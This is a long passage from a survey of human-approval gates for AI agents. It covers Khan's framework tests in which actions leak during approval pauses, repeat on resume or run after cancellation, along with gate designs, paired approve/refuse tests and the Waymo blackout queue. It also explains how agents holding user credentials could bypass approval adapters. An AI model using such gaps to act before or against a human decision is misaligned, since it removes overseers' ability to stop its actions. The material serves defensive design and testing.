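- The approver decided under the version of the policy, and the state of the log, that the system fixed at the start.
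- The action matches the digest in the approval record. If the approver edited it, the record holds digests of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter accepts only the result.
- Any reused or automatic decision meets its own conditions.

The last condition allows some approvals to be reused without making them permanent. An earlier decision can settle a new request only if the relevant context and the policy haven't changed and the earlier approver's credentials are still sufficient. The system then writes a new record that points to the original decision. At the hospital, last month's approval of 60 pumps wouldn't carry over if the context included stock levels and these had changed.

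Bindschaedler and colleagues tested reuse by replaying 271,035 public records. In the table, "disagreement" is the share of all cases in which the reused decision differed from the person's actual decision.

| Type of work | Records | Reviews avoided by reuse | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| Translation | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% |

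For writing suggestions, about 38 per cent of the reused decisions contradicted the recorded one. People often choose differently even when the recorded context looks the same, which is a good reason to make approvals single-use by default. An additional rule that let certain short translations skip review did worse, with about 63 per cent disagreement. Bindschaedler and colleagues could use the log to trace those disagreements to that rule. Two different translations can both be good, so disagreement isn't necessarily error.

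They also tested the software that checks whether a workflow contains the required approvals. It correctly classified all 999 artificial plans, including those with deliberate faults. They didn't run the design in a live system, compare it with an existing one or test whether an agent could get around the adapter. The public records contained no proof of reviewers' credentials, so the reuse figures measure only how often contexts recurred.

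The adapter also works only if the agent has no other way to act. Programming agents often have access to the user's own credentials, which would let them bypass the adapter. The design assumes one decision-maker per gate, so the hospital's two-manager rule would need an extension that deals with conflicts of interest and whether the managers decide independently.

### Provable Authority: specified only

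*Provable Authority* comes from five executives of ChainIT, a company that sells identity and payment technology. The paper specifies a protocol for people, organisations and agents, but reports no test of it. In one example, a finance director and a second approver must authorise a $60,000 wire transfer. If a fraudster changes the recipient's bank account after the first approval, the digest changes and that approval no longer applies.

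The protocol also prevents payments that are valid individually from exceeding a limit together, which exact approvals can't do. Suppose an agent has $5,000 left in its monthly allowance and submits two payments of $4,000 at the same moment. A system that checked both against the same balance would pay both. The protocol reserves the money before it issues an execution credential, so only one payment can proceed. The hospital could use the same method against split orders. With a monthly limit of $100,000 on purchases that don't need two approvers, the third of four $45,000 pump orders would fail.

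Existing payment systems don't generally accept ChainIT's credentials, so a bank or intermediary would have to run the checks before submitting a payment. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol can't stop an authorised person from being deceived, or two approvers from colluding. A compromise of ChainIT's signing infrastructure would also undermine the protocol.

### What to record, and the cost to privacy

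If the hospital receives 80 pumps instead of 60, an investigator needs to know whether the managers approved the wrong quantity or the system changed it. Tsipursky recommends recording the agent, the limits of its delegation, the person who decided, the version of the transaction they saw and their answer. Bindschaedler and colleagues would add the supporting evidence, the times, the policy version and the version of the software that produced the screen. With the software version, an investigator could discover that the screen had cut off the delivery address. Gervais wants records to distinguish a new human confirmation from an action that ran under an earlier rule, since people might otherwise call both "human-approved".

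A record this detailed can expose who works with whom, which suppliers the hospital uses and which wards are short of equipment. It doesn't need to contain fingerprints or face scans, because with WebAuthn the user's device can check these and send only a signed result. Outside organisations can also receive less of the record. The supplier, for example, needs evidence that two authorised managers approved the order, but not the hospital's stock records.

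Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. Tsipursky advises organisations to agree on retention periods before they start, while Blackburn and colleagues make their evidence records permanent. The hospital could keep only the digest permanently and delete the details after a set period, but nobody could then reconstruct what the managers saw from the digest. The digest also doesn't guarantee secrecy, because anyone who could guess every field of a routine order could compute the digest and confirm the guess, unless the hospital kept the nonce private.

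## Holding the action and carrying out the decision

The hospital's two managers may answer hours apart. Until they have answered, the runtime (the software that runs the agent's steps) must hold the pump order. It must then carry out whatever they decide.

### Pausing and resuming

A program that simply waited for the answer would lose the order if the computer restarted, so the runtime usually saves the order and stops. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for company software, sets out the steps:

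1. The runtime saves a snapshot of the request, including the tool, its parameters, the records they refer to and the risk assessment.
2. It sends the request to the approvers named in the tool's permission policy.
3. It suspends that line of work and tells the agent that approval is pending.
4. If the approvers agree, it reloads the snapshot and continues from the same point with the same parameters.
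5. If they refuse, it gives the agent their reason, which the agent can pass on to the user.

The agent can do other work in the meantime, such as comparing prices for tubing or telling a ward that the pumps are awaiting approval. One undecided order shouldn't stop all purchasing, so the runtime must identify exactly which actions have to wait.

Approval often happens in a separate system. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead make it a step in the workflow, so the record of the decision stays with the work it controls.

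### Four conditions for a sound stop

Khan's four guarantees each cover one moment at which a person might try to stop an agent:

| Moment | Condition | How the pump order could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | No gated action in the run executes before the decision | The agent pays the supplier's deposit while the managers are still reading |
| Refusal | A refused action never executes | A manager refuses the deposit, but the bank has already sent it |
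| Resumption | Each action executes at most once | The agent reserves the same 60 pumps twice |
| Cancellation or timeout | Nothing further takes effect once the person sees that the run has stopped | The screen shows "cancelled", and the order reaches the supplier a second later |

The conditions apply at the commit point, so an agent may go on calculating and drafting during a pause.

No framework guarantees all these conditions in a formal specification. Khan inferred them from the names of the controls, the vendors' documentation and practical guides. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes pausing "graph execution", which suggests that the whole workflow pauses, not just one branch. Khan therefore calls the failures a mismatch between what operators expect and what they get, and leaves it to each framework's maintainers to say whether a particular gap is a bug.

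### Why ordinary software breaks them

The first two conditions fail because frameworks run independent branches at the same time. For example, one branch might request the managers' approval for the pump order while another pays the deposit. The request suspends only its own branch, so the deposit has already been paid by the time a manager refuses. Khan calls this a "sibling leak".

The third condition fails in some frameworks because they save their state only between steps. After a pause, they run the interrupted step again from its beginning. If that step reserved the pumps and then asked for approval, the agent reserves them again when it resumes.

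Cancellation can fail because many tools run on a separate thread, a line of execution that the main program can't always interrupt. The main program may report that it has cancelled the run while the thread is still sending the order. A timeout can also leave the thread running.

These are familiar faults in software that does several things at once. They can occur without an attacker or a misbehaving model, so a better model wouldn't remove them.

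### Six frameworks tested without a model

Khan tested the frameworks with small fixed programs that did not use a language model, so any failure had to come from the framework. Each program contained one control, such as an approval gate, and an action that wrote a line to a log at its commit point. Khan defined in advance what would count as a violation, then checked when and how often the line appeared.

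| Framework | Acts during the approval pause | Repeats an action on resuming | Acts after cancellation | Acts after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No gate to test | Not tested | Yes | No, but see below |
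| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five frameworks with a gate before the action had the leak. Khan left the sixth, CrewAI, out of that count because it collected human feedback only after a tool had run. The five include only four separate designs, because LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph.

A "yes" under cancellation means at least one common set-up failed. In three of the Python frameworks, tools that the runtime could interrupt stopped cleanly, but the same tools running on a separate thread did not. An operator who sees a "cancel" button cannot tell which kind of tool is running.

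Designers can choose how a framework handles timeouts. OpenAI's framework rejects a timeout on a tool that it can't interrupt. CrewAI reports the timeout only after the action has finished, so the user waits past the deadline and the action happens anyway.

LangGraph finishes the step containing the approval gate before it returns control to anyone who could refuse, so a faster approver wouldn't stop other actions in that step from running. When Khan generated 1,000 random workflows, all 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the gate executed during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions after the gate on its own branch. In a separate demonstration, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before a scripted refusal.

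Khan also tried Temporal, an engine that records each completed step so that a workflow can recover after a crash. It didn't repeat completed work, but a parallel action still ran while the workflow waited for a decision, and actions could still take effect after a cancellation or timeout. Temporal isn't documented as preventing either problem. A company that adopted such an engine would avoid repeating the reservation, but would still need a way to hold the deposit until a decision was made.

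### How often models trigger the leak

The leak occurs only if the agent tries to do several things in one step. To see how often models do this, Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential action and two harmless lookups, and ran each task 100 times per model. Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran three tasks already known to cause the problem, again 100 times each.

| Model | Put the consequential action and a lookup in one step (ten tasks) | Action executed during the pause (three tasks) |
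|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not run |
| DeepSeek (two versions) | 0% | 0 of 300 |

In total, an action executed during the pause in 215 of 1,200 live runs, including every run in which a model combined the calls. When the GPT-4o runs were repeated on LlamaIndex and LangGraph.js, this happened in 121 and 143 runs out of 300, respectively.

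The two columns measure different things. In the first experiment, the call beside the consequential action was a harmless lookup, which can safely run during a pause. In the live runs, Khan's workflow put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another. These runs confirm that the framework doesn't hold an action on a separate branch from the pause, but they don't show that 18 per cent of ordinary approvals would fail.

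The rate was much lower on more natural tasks. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench and recorded 431 turns in which a model used tools. The models mostly gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 turns with a gated action also included a lookup. GPT-4o made two or more changes in nine of its 52 turns with a gated action, while Claude never did.

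Whether a model issues several actions together seems to depend more on the type of task than on the model's caution. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent effects, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it issued both actions together in all 500 runs. An instruction to "order the pumps and pay the deposit" has the same form. Tasks that need at least two changes aren't rare in τ-bench. Its reference solutions show 45 among the 115 retail tasks and 15 among the 50 airline tasks.

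Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures. Five involved parallel approvals, six involved repeated work and two involved cancellation. None of the five reports on parallel approvals describes an action that took effect while someone was deciding. Users may not notice when this happens, but so far the evidence for it comes from Khan's experiments, not from reported harm.

### A gate outside the framework

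If branches run in parallel and a gate stops only its own branch, a designer has three options. The designer can run consequential branches one at a time, which is slower, let some actions proceed while another branch is held, or send every action to a checkpoint that the framework's scheduler doesn't control.

Khan built the third option as a separate program called SoundGate. A short wrapper around each tool submits the action to the gate and performs it only if the gate releases it. The gate applies these rules in order:

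1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If an approver has rejected this action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it.
5. Otherwise, release it.

In the hospital, the deposit would wait at the fourth rule, even though the framework's scheduler was ready to pay it. Price comparisons would continue, because the gate holds only the action submitted to it, not the whole run.

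The gate identifies an action by its run and a key, such as "deposit for order 17", which must stay the same when the agent retries. If the software generates a new key each time, the gate treats a repeated payment as a new one. If two different orders share a key within a run, the gate refuses the second. Sharing a key is the easier mistake to notice, because someone will ask about the missing order.

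None of the 1,200 live runs leaked when every action was routed through the gate. The gate also blocked every violation that Khan had found in the six frameworks. To check that it didn't obstruct legitimate work, Khan ran 20 τ-bench retail conversations in which the gate received immediate approval for each change. It released all 20 changes, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds. The test was small, but the delay is trivial compared with the time a manager would spend reading.

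The gate is fail-closed, so if the wrapper can't reach it, the action doesn't happen. The gate can't undo an action it has released, and it treats each stage of a longer transaction separately. For example, if a card payment has separate authorisation and capture stages, refusing the capture leaves the authorisation in place until someone cancels it.

### What the proofs cover

Khan formally verified the gate's rules for releasing, holding and refusing actions, using mathematical methods that cover every case the specification allows, not just the examples tried in ordinary testing. One tool proved that the rules hold for requests that arrive one after another. A second checked all 74.8 million states of a small version with simultaneous requests and found no violation. A third extended the result to any number of runs and actions.

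These proofs apply to a model of the gate. To test whether the working program matches the model, Khan gave both the same random requests, about 12 million operations in all, and their results never differed. Another tool checked small cases of simultaneous access in the program itself. These checks are strong evidence that the program follows the model, but they don't prove it. The work also exposed two faults, one of which could have released the same action twice.

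The proofs don't cover the operating system, the network or the approver. The gate checks that a decision carries a code made with a secret key, so anyone who obtains the key can approve an action, even if they aren't entitled to.

Most importantly, the guarantee holds only if every consequential action passes through the gate. The wrapper takes only 22 lines of Python, but a developer has to find every tool that needs it. If the hospital wraps its ordering tool but forgets the one that pays deposits, the payment goes out without warning. Bindschaedler and colleagues' adapter has the same weakness.

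The operating system can enforce part of this assumption. Khan ran the Python frameworks in a restricted environment where the gate was the only reachable network address. A forgotten tool then failed with a connection error, which a developer would notice and could fix. Network restrictions don't stop a tool from writing to a shared file that another program acts on, so Khan used separate restrictions for files and for communication between programs. All of these methods were specific to Linux.

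### Stopping refused work and finishing approved work

Khan's conditions don't require the system to finish approved work. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds this requirement by giving the system two duties. Refusal safety means that no refused action takes effect after the decision, even if the system later undoes the action. Authorisation completeness means that every approved action finishes within a set limit, provided it is still possible and any conditions on the approval still hold.

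At any moment, the work still owed is:

pending actions = actions authorised by the latest decision − actions completed

If the managers approve the pumps but refuse a maintenance contract offered with them, the system must complete the pump purchase and block the contract. A single "approved" or "rejected" label for the whole request couldn't record both decisions.

Deng and colleagues tested both duties with pairs of runs in τ-bench's retail environment. Both runs in a pair started from the same customer records and the same proposed action, but the person approved the action in one and refused it in the other. The researchers then checked the records for the result rather than relying on the agent's claim to have finished.

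| Model | Approved actions completed | Refused actions executed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The models executed none of the 300 refused actions and completed 293 of the 300 approved ones. A model with a true failure rate of up to 3.7 per cent could plausibly produce no failures in 100 attempts, so these results don't prove that the models would never execute a refused action.

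The seven unfinished cases had different causes. In one, the agent confused the address in a customer's profile with the address on an order. In another, the agent carried out one of two approved cancellations and then asked again about the other. In a third, the agent found a price difference and asked for confirmation, which may have been right. Deng and colleagues count that case as unfinished but keep it apart from clear omissions. Of a further 3,300 approvals, 68 remained unfinished.

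Refusing an action may be easier for a model than finishing an approved one, because refusing only requires it to leave something alone. To finish an approved job, it has to keep track of which action the person approved and what remains to be done, sometimes across a long conversation. GPT-6.1-Sol's completions rose from 142 to 150 out of 150 on a matched set of tasks when the exact scope of the approval was restated, but the set was too small to rule out chance.

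### Approvals that the runtime loses

Deng and colleagues next kept the models' proposed actions fixed and tested the runtimes. In Google's Agent Development Kit, an agent asked a person to approve two cancellations at once. When the person approved both in one reply, the runtime carried out only one. This happened in all three tasks for each of the three models. It didn't happen when the person sent two separate replies, so the fault lay in how the runtime processed the combined reply.

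CrewAI lost more approved actions, omitting 336 of 672, although it correctly stopped all 672 refused ones. After some pauses involving parallel or branching work, it recorded the approval but never rescheduled the approved step. The saved business records were intact, but the instruction to return to the waiting step was missing. When Deng and colleagues repaired the scheduling in a copy of the code, all 672 approved actions finished.

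The 672 cases repeat 42 original proposals in different arrangements, so the 50 per cent loss isn't an estimate of what CrewAI's users experience. Deng and colleagues also used a later release than the one in which Khan found no gate before the action, and they attached human feedback to a step in a workflow.

LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK lost no approved work in comparable tests, but both had failed Khan's test of parallel actions. A hospital that tested only whether approved orders went through could therefore choose a runtime that also pays deposits before anyone has approved them.

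### Workflows that act after "Reject"

The people who build a workflow can also connect the approval or refusal wrongly. Deng and colleagues examined public workflows for n8n, a tool for assembling automated processes from ready-made blocks. From 5,606 workflows, they selected 100 whose approval paths looked possible to interpret. They could compare approval and refusal fairly in 59 of these.

Four of the 59 carried out the protected action after the person chose "Reject". Three had an approval step but never checked the answer, so one sent a customer a reply, another queued a video for production and the third published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch set the status to "Approved". Changing the status to "Pending" fixed it.

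All four would pass an inspection that only checked for an approval gate. A test that only used approvals would also miss the fault, because the action is supposed to happen in that case. A test that only used refusals would pass a workflow that never did anything. Deng and colleagues illustrate this with two artificial agents. One always acted, so it completed all 100 approved actions but also all 100 refused ones. The other never acted, so it handled every refusal correctly but completed none of the approved actions.

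A paired test shows whether the person's answer changes the result. For the pump order, the hospital could run the same draft through a test copy of its system twice, approving it once and refusing it once, and then check the supplier's test inbox. It should find exactly one order, the approved one. The hospital would need more paired tests for parallel actions and for restarts, because the faults in CrewAI and Google's kit appeared only in particular arrangements.

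The four failures make up 6.8 per cent of the workflows compared, but the researchers chose workflows they could interpret rather than sampling at random. They describe their results as evidence of how approvals fail, not of how often they fail in use.

### When conditions change after the yes

An approval can also stop being valid before the agent acts on it. Deng and colleagues tested this with simulated bank transfers in Agno, another agent framework. A person approved a transfer on condition that the account kept a minimum reserve, but another authorised payment reduced the balance before the agent resumed. With each of the three models, the agent still made the transfer in all four such cases, and the account fell below its reserve.

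In a second test, the person withdrew one transfer and approved a different one. The runtime executed the old transfer before it processed the new instruction, again in four cases per model. The new message was in the conversation, but the old approval was still in the runtime's saved state. In the same way, a hospital could order 60 even after a manager types "buy 40 instead".

In a third test, the agent passed the remaining approved work to a specialist agent. Some of that work was never done in seven cases with Claude Haiku 5.5, one with DeepSeek and none with GPT-6.1-Sol. Deng and colleagues had to adapt the procedure for two of the models, so these numbers are not a fair basis for ranking the models.

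### Why Faramesh decides again

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, proposes a control system that deals with changed conditions by checking an action again after a person approves it. The system gives one of three answers to each proposed action:

- **Permit** lets the action execute now.
- **Defer** suspends it until something changes, such as the arrival of a human approval.
- **Deny** ends the attempt.

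The answer depends on the action A, the policy P and the current state of the system S:

decision = Eval(A, P, S)

An action may execute only if the decision is "permit". When a human approves an action, the approval becomes part of S and the system evaluates the action again, rather than permitting it directly.

Suppose the hospital's policy requires two approvals for the pumps and enough money in the quarterly budget. On Monday there is enough money, but nobody has approved the order, so the system defers it. On Tuesday another department spends most of the money. On Wednesday the second manager approves the order. If that approval released the order directly, the hospital would exceed its budget. Under Fatmi's design, the system checks both requirements again and denies the order because there is too little money.

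A second reason for having one function make every decision is that the same action, policy and state then always give the same answer, so an investigator can rerun an old case to see why the system permitted the action. If a manager's click could release an order by a separate route, the investigator would have to reconstruct that route too.

The second check catches only changes that are recorded in the state and covered by the policy, so it would miss a ward closure that nobody had recorded. It can also block an order that the managers approved, without their knowledge. The hospital should tell them which rule was responsible, since they may be able to find the money elsewhere.

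Time can also pass between the permit and the action. Fatmi's permits can carry an expiry time, after which the system must evaluate the action again, and an operator can revoke an unused permit. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives an example from financial trading. A system authorises an order under version 41 of an agent's authority and queues it. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42 even though nobody has edited the policy. A checkpoint rejects the order just before it would reach the broker, because its version number is out of date.

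Even this leaves a brief gap between the last check and the commit point. Shajari accepts that the protection is only as strong as the mechanism that commits the action. The hospital can close the gap for a budget check by reserving the money when it issues the permit, as in Blackburn and colleagues' payment protocol.

Fatmi's system also blocks duplicates, but it identifies an action by a digest of its content, whereas Khan's gate uses a run and a key. If a ward needs to order the same tubing twice, Fatmi's system could block the second order as a duplicate. To prevent this, each order would need a distinguishing detail, such as an order number, or the system would need a policy that allows repeats.

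The evidence for Faramesh comes from its developer's tests on one computer. When Fatmi sent a million copies of one request through 64 simultaneous processes, the action never executed twice. In 200 trials with a timeout or an emergency shutdown, the system always denied or deferred the action. Fatmi also reports that none of the listed attempts to bypass the system succeeded. However, the paper gives a coverage score of 0.9993 in normal operation, which by its definition means that about seven in 10,000 attempts executed without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced in the test, but a system presented as impossible to bypass should have blocked those too.

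## What happens when nobody answers

If one of the hospital's managers is on leave, even a correctly built confirmation gate can hold the pump order for weeks. The hospital has to decide in advance how long the system should wait for an answer and what it should do if none comes.

### Five responses to silence

| Response | In the pump order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The draft stays open until both managers answer | The wards may run short of pumps |
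| Expire as a refusal | The system closes the request when the quotation expires on Friday | A sound order fails because someone was away |
| Pass to a deputy | Another eligible manager receives the request | The deputy may know less about the wards |
| Continue within narrower limits | The agent rents five pumps for a week, under a limit the managers set earlier | The limit may not suit the situation |
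| Move to a safe state | The agent releases any pumps it has reserved and keeps the draft | Some systems have no safe state nearby |

A design can combine several responses to silence. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a developers' guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes saved workflows that can wait for months or years without keeping an agent running. A developer can set a time limit, such as seven days, after which the workflow escalates or rejects the request. Another example sends a reminder after four hours and escalates to a manager after 24. The sample code for that escalation only writes a line in a log, so the developer still has to find a manager with the authority to answer.

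Those intervals wouldn't suit every order. If the agent asked about the pumps on Thursday afternoon, escalating after 24 hours would leave a deputy almost no time before the quotation expired. The deputy can't be the manager who has already approved the order. When a request expires, the system should record that nobody answered, not that a manager refused.

If cutting an agent off would cause a significant loss, it can be useful to reduce what the agent may do instead. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this through legal agreements that software can read and apply to each of the agent's actions. The responsible person sets the limits beforehand, and they still apply when communication is poor. The proposal is untested and depends on that person having foreseen the situation.

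### Where a system can safely stop

An email left in a drafts folder does no harm apart from the delay. A car that stops in a junction takes up space other traffic needs, and the danger around it can change within seconds. An aeroplane can't stop in flight, and its fuel limits how long it can wait for instructions.

How much an unanswered request matters depends on what the system's design expects of its operator. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "conditional autonomy" for systems whose operator can look away but must be prepared to step in on request. Under "high autonomy", the operator can safely leave the system alone in certain circumstances. A highly autonomous system therefore needs a safe way to manage without an answer.

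For road vehicles, SAE International's standard on driving automation calls the goal a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. United Nations Regulation 157 sets rules for the manoeuvre that gets a vehicle there, for cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways. When such a car asks its driver to take over and gets no response, it normally has to wait at least ten seconds before starting the manoeuvre. It then switches on its hazard lights and slows down, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds, so it has to be able to drive safely throughout the wait.

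Operators of unmanned aircraft program a lost-link procedure before take-off, which the aircraft follows if its radio connection to the pilot fails. Typically the aircraft flies to a chosen point and circles while it tries to reconnect, then returns to base or lands at a preselected site. In American airspace it can transmit the code 7400 to tell air traffic controllers that it has lost its link. The pilot can't carry out controllers' instructions without the link, so controllers need to be able to predict the aircraft's route and keep other traffic away from it.

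In both cases people approve the fallback before the journey begins, and a definite event triggers it, either a missed deadline or a lost signal. A slow answer over a working connection is harder to handle because it might still arrive in the next few seconds.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. The robotaxi company Waymo had hundreds of driverless cars on the streets. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it should proceed. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

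Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. A car that had asked for confirmation waited until a remote worker dealt with the request. Workers usually did so promptly, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which added to the congestion.

The timeline below draws on the filing and on *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026), a San Francisco Chronicle article based on the mayor's text messages and reprinted by Mass Transit.

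| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first traffic signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable problems |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning some cars to depots because its own buildings have lost power |
| 4 p.m. | The company tells the Chronicle that it is still serving the city |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests surge |
| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
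| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up efforts to park or recall cars |
| 8:24 p.m. | The co-chief executive texts that all the locations he reported are clear |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, almost two per car. Some later accounts, including one from SFCTA, the city's transport planning authority, describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure matches the number of stops. Waymo says the count also includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the remaining cases people had to retrieve it.

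The same cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, so they could usually handle a junction without working lights. But even a small share of cases where a car was unsure produced more questions than the staff could answer in time.

### Effects on the streets and emergency services

Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing. Some robotaxis blocked others. Stanford CIS, a university centre on law and technology, pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote workers handle each car separately. One passenger told Transport Topics (2025) that he tried customer support for about three minutes from a stopped car, then gave up and walked.

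The effects on emergency services were more serious. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo vehicles directly hindered crews. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reported from a March hearing that city buses were stuck too.

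City staff couldn't get an answer from the company either. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The people who could see which cars were in the way couldn't instruct those cars directly. In two cases, first responders moved a car themselves.

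The outage also exposed a gap in the cars' fallback behaviour, which seems to have handled a lost connection better than a long queue for remote staff. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo explained that a car which loses contact with remote staff can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over, which resembles a lost-link procedure. But a car in a long queue hadn't necessarily lost contact, and the filing describes such cars as waiting.

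Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that at a regulator's conference on 9 January, Waymo declined to say how many vehicles had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo disclosed the figures three weeks later, but at the March hearing it still wouldn't tell city supervisors how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

### What Waymo and California changed

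Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces the number of requests. A sudden rise in questions about dead signals also triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. At the hearing, the company said it had also improved staffing for major incidents and given its hotline dispatchers more training. It didn't say how many extra staff it had hired.

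California was already preparing stricter rules under a 2024 law. The California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also electronically mark an area that driverless vehicles must avoid. Companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets out of it, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the emergency provisions to 1 July 2026.

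These rules give city officials a faster way to reach the company and some authority over where its cars go. They don't set a deadline for the company to answer its cars' requests for confirmation. A company could therefore order its fleet out of a blacked-out area within two minutes while some of the cars were stopped at dark traffic lights, waiting for confirmation.

Waymo cars were involved in traffic jams again within days of the new rules, during the Fourth of July celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that the mayor responded by asking for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. Those jams may have had a different cause, but large public events also cause trouble for many vehicles at once.

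### How the queue grows

A service with plenty of spare capacity can suddenly fail. Suppose 1,000 vehicles share 40 remote staff, who take 30 seconds to answer each request and so can answer 80 a minute between them. On an ordinary day, each vehicle sends one request every 30 minutes, so about 33 arrive each minute and the staff are busy less than half the time.

During a blackout, each vehicle reaches another doubtful junction three minutes after its last answer. If the staff answered everyone immediately, they would face more than 280 requests a minute. They can still answer only 80, so a queue forms until the waiting itself slows the arrival of new requests. The average response time is then:

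response time = vehicles ÷ answers per minute − minutes between an answer and the next request

= 1,000 ÷ 80 − 3 = 9.5 minutes

The staff therefore need 12.5 minutes to answer every vehicle once. Each vehicle drives for three of those minutes and waits for the other 9.5, including the 30 seconds its own answer takes. At any moment, 760 of the 1,000 vehicles are waiting.

These numbers aren't an estimate of what happened in San Francisco, because Waymo's filing gives neither the request rate nor the response times. But the invented fleet has one staff member for every 25 vehicles, while Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43.

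At the March hearing, a supervisor questioned Waymo's reliance on workers in the Philippines. The connection adds little to the delay, because a message takes a median of 250 milliseconds each way from overseas and 150 from American centres. Workers far from the city might be slower to realise that a whole district had lost power, though the company said location had made no difference.

### Reserve staff, area answers and rules made beforehand

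The same formula shows how different measures would affect the invented fleet:

| Change | Response time | Vehicles waiting |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 9.5 minutes | 760 of 1,000 |
| 80 staff instead of 40 | 3.25 minutes | 520 of 1,000 |
| Half the vehicles withdrawn | 3.25 minutes | 260 of 500 |
| Area answers remove three in four requests | 0.5 minutes | 40 of 1,000 |
| Two staff must confirm each request | 22 minutes | 880 of 1,000 |

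Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who has advised the American road safety regulator, told Reuters that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, Cyprus Mail, 2026). Reserve staff help with problems that nobody foresaw, but they are expensive. Doubling the staff in the invented fleet would still leave more than half the vehicles waiting. Eliminating the queue would take about 143 people, who would be busy only about 12 per cent of the time on a normal day.

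Withdrawing vehicles shortens the queue without reducing the number in motion, which depends on how fast the staff answer. With half the fleet gone, 240 vehicles would still be moving. This is a strong reason to suspend a service early. Waymo suspended its rides almost an hour after the surge began, and its new alert could shorten that delay. However, vehicles heading for a depot may also meet dark signals and need answers on the way.

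An area answer applies one decision to every vehicle making the same request. If it removed three of every four requests, each vehicle would drive for 12 minutes between requests and the original 40 staff could just keep up. In practice requests arrive in bunches, so some vehicles would still wait longer than 30 seconds. One mistaken answer would also affect hundreds of vehicles. A remote worker can safely tell all the cars in a district that the traffic signals there aren't working, but each car still has to check for pedestrians and cross traffic itself.

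Some measures against careless approval would lengthen a queue. Blycha and colleagues suggest responding to a flood of escalations with narrower limits or a second approver. A second approver may help when tired reviewers approve everything by reflex, but in the invented fleet, adding one would more than double the response time. Narrower limits help only if the system refuses actions outside them. If it sends those actions to a person, the queue grows.

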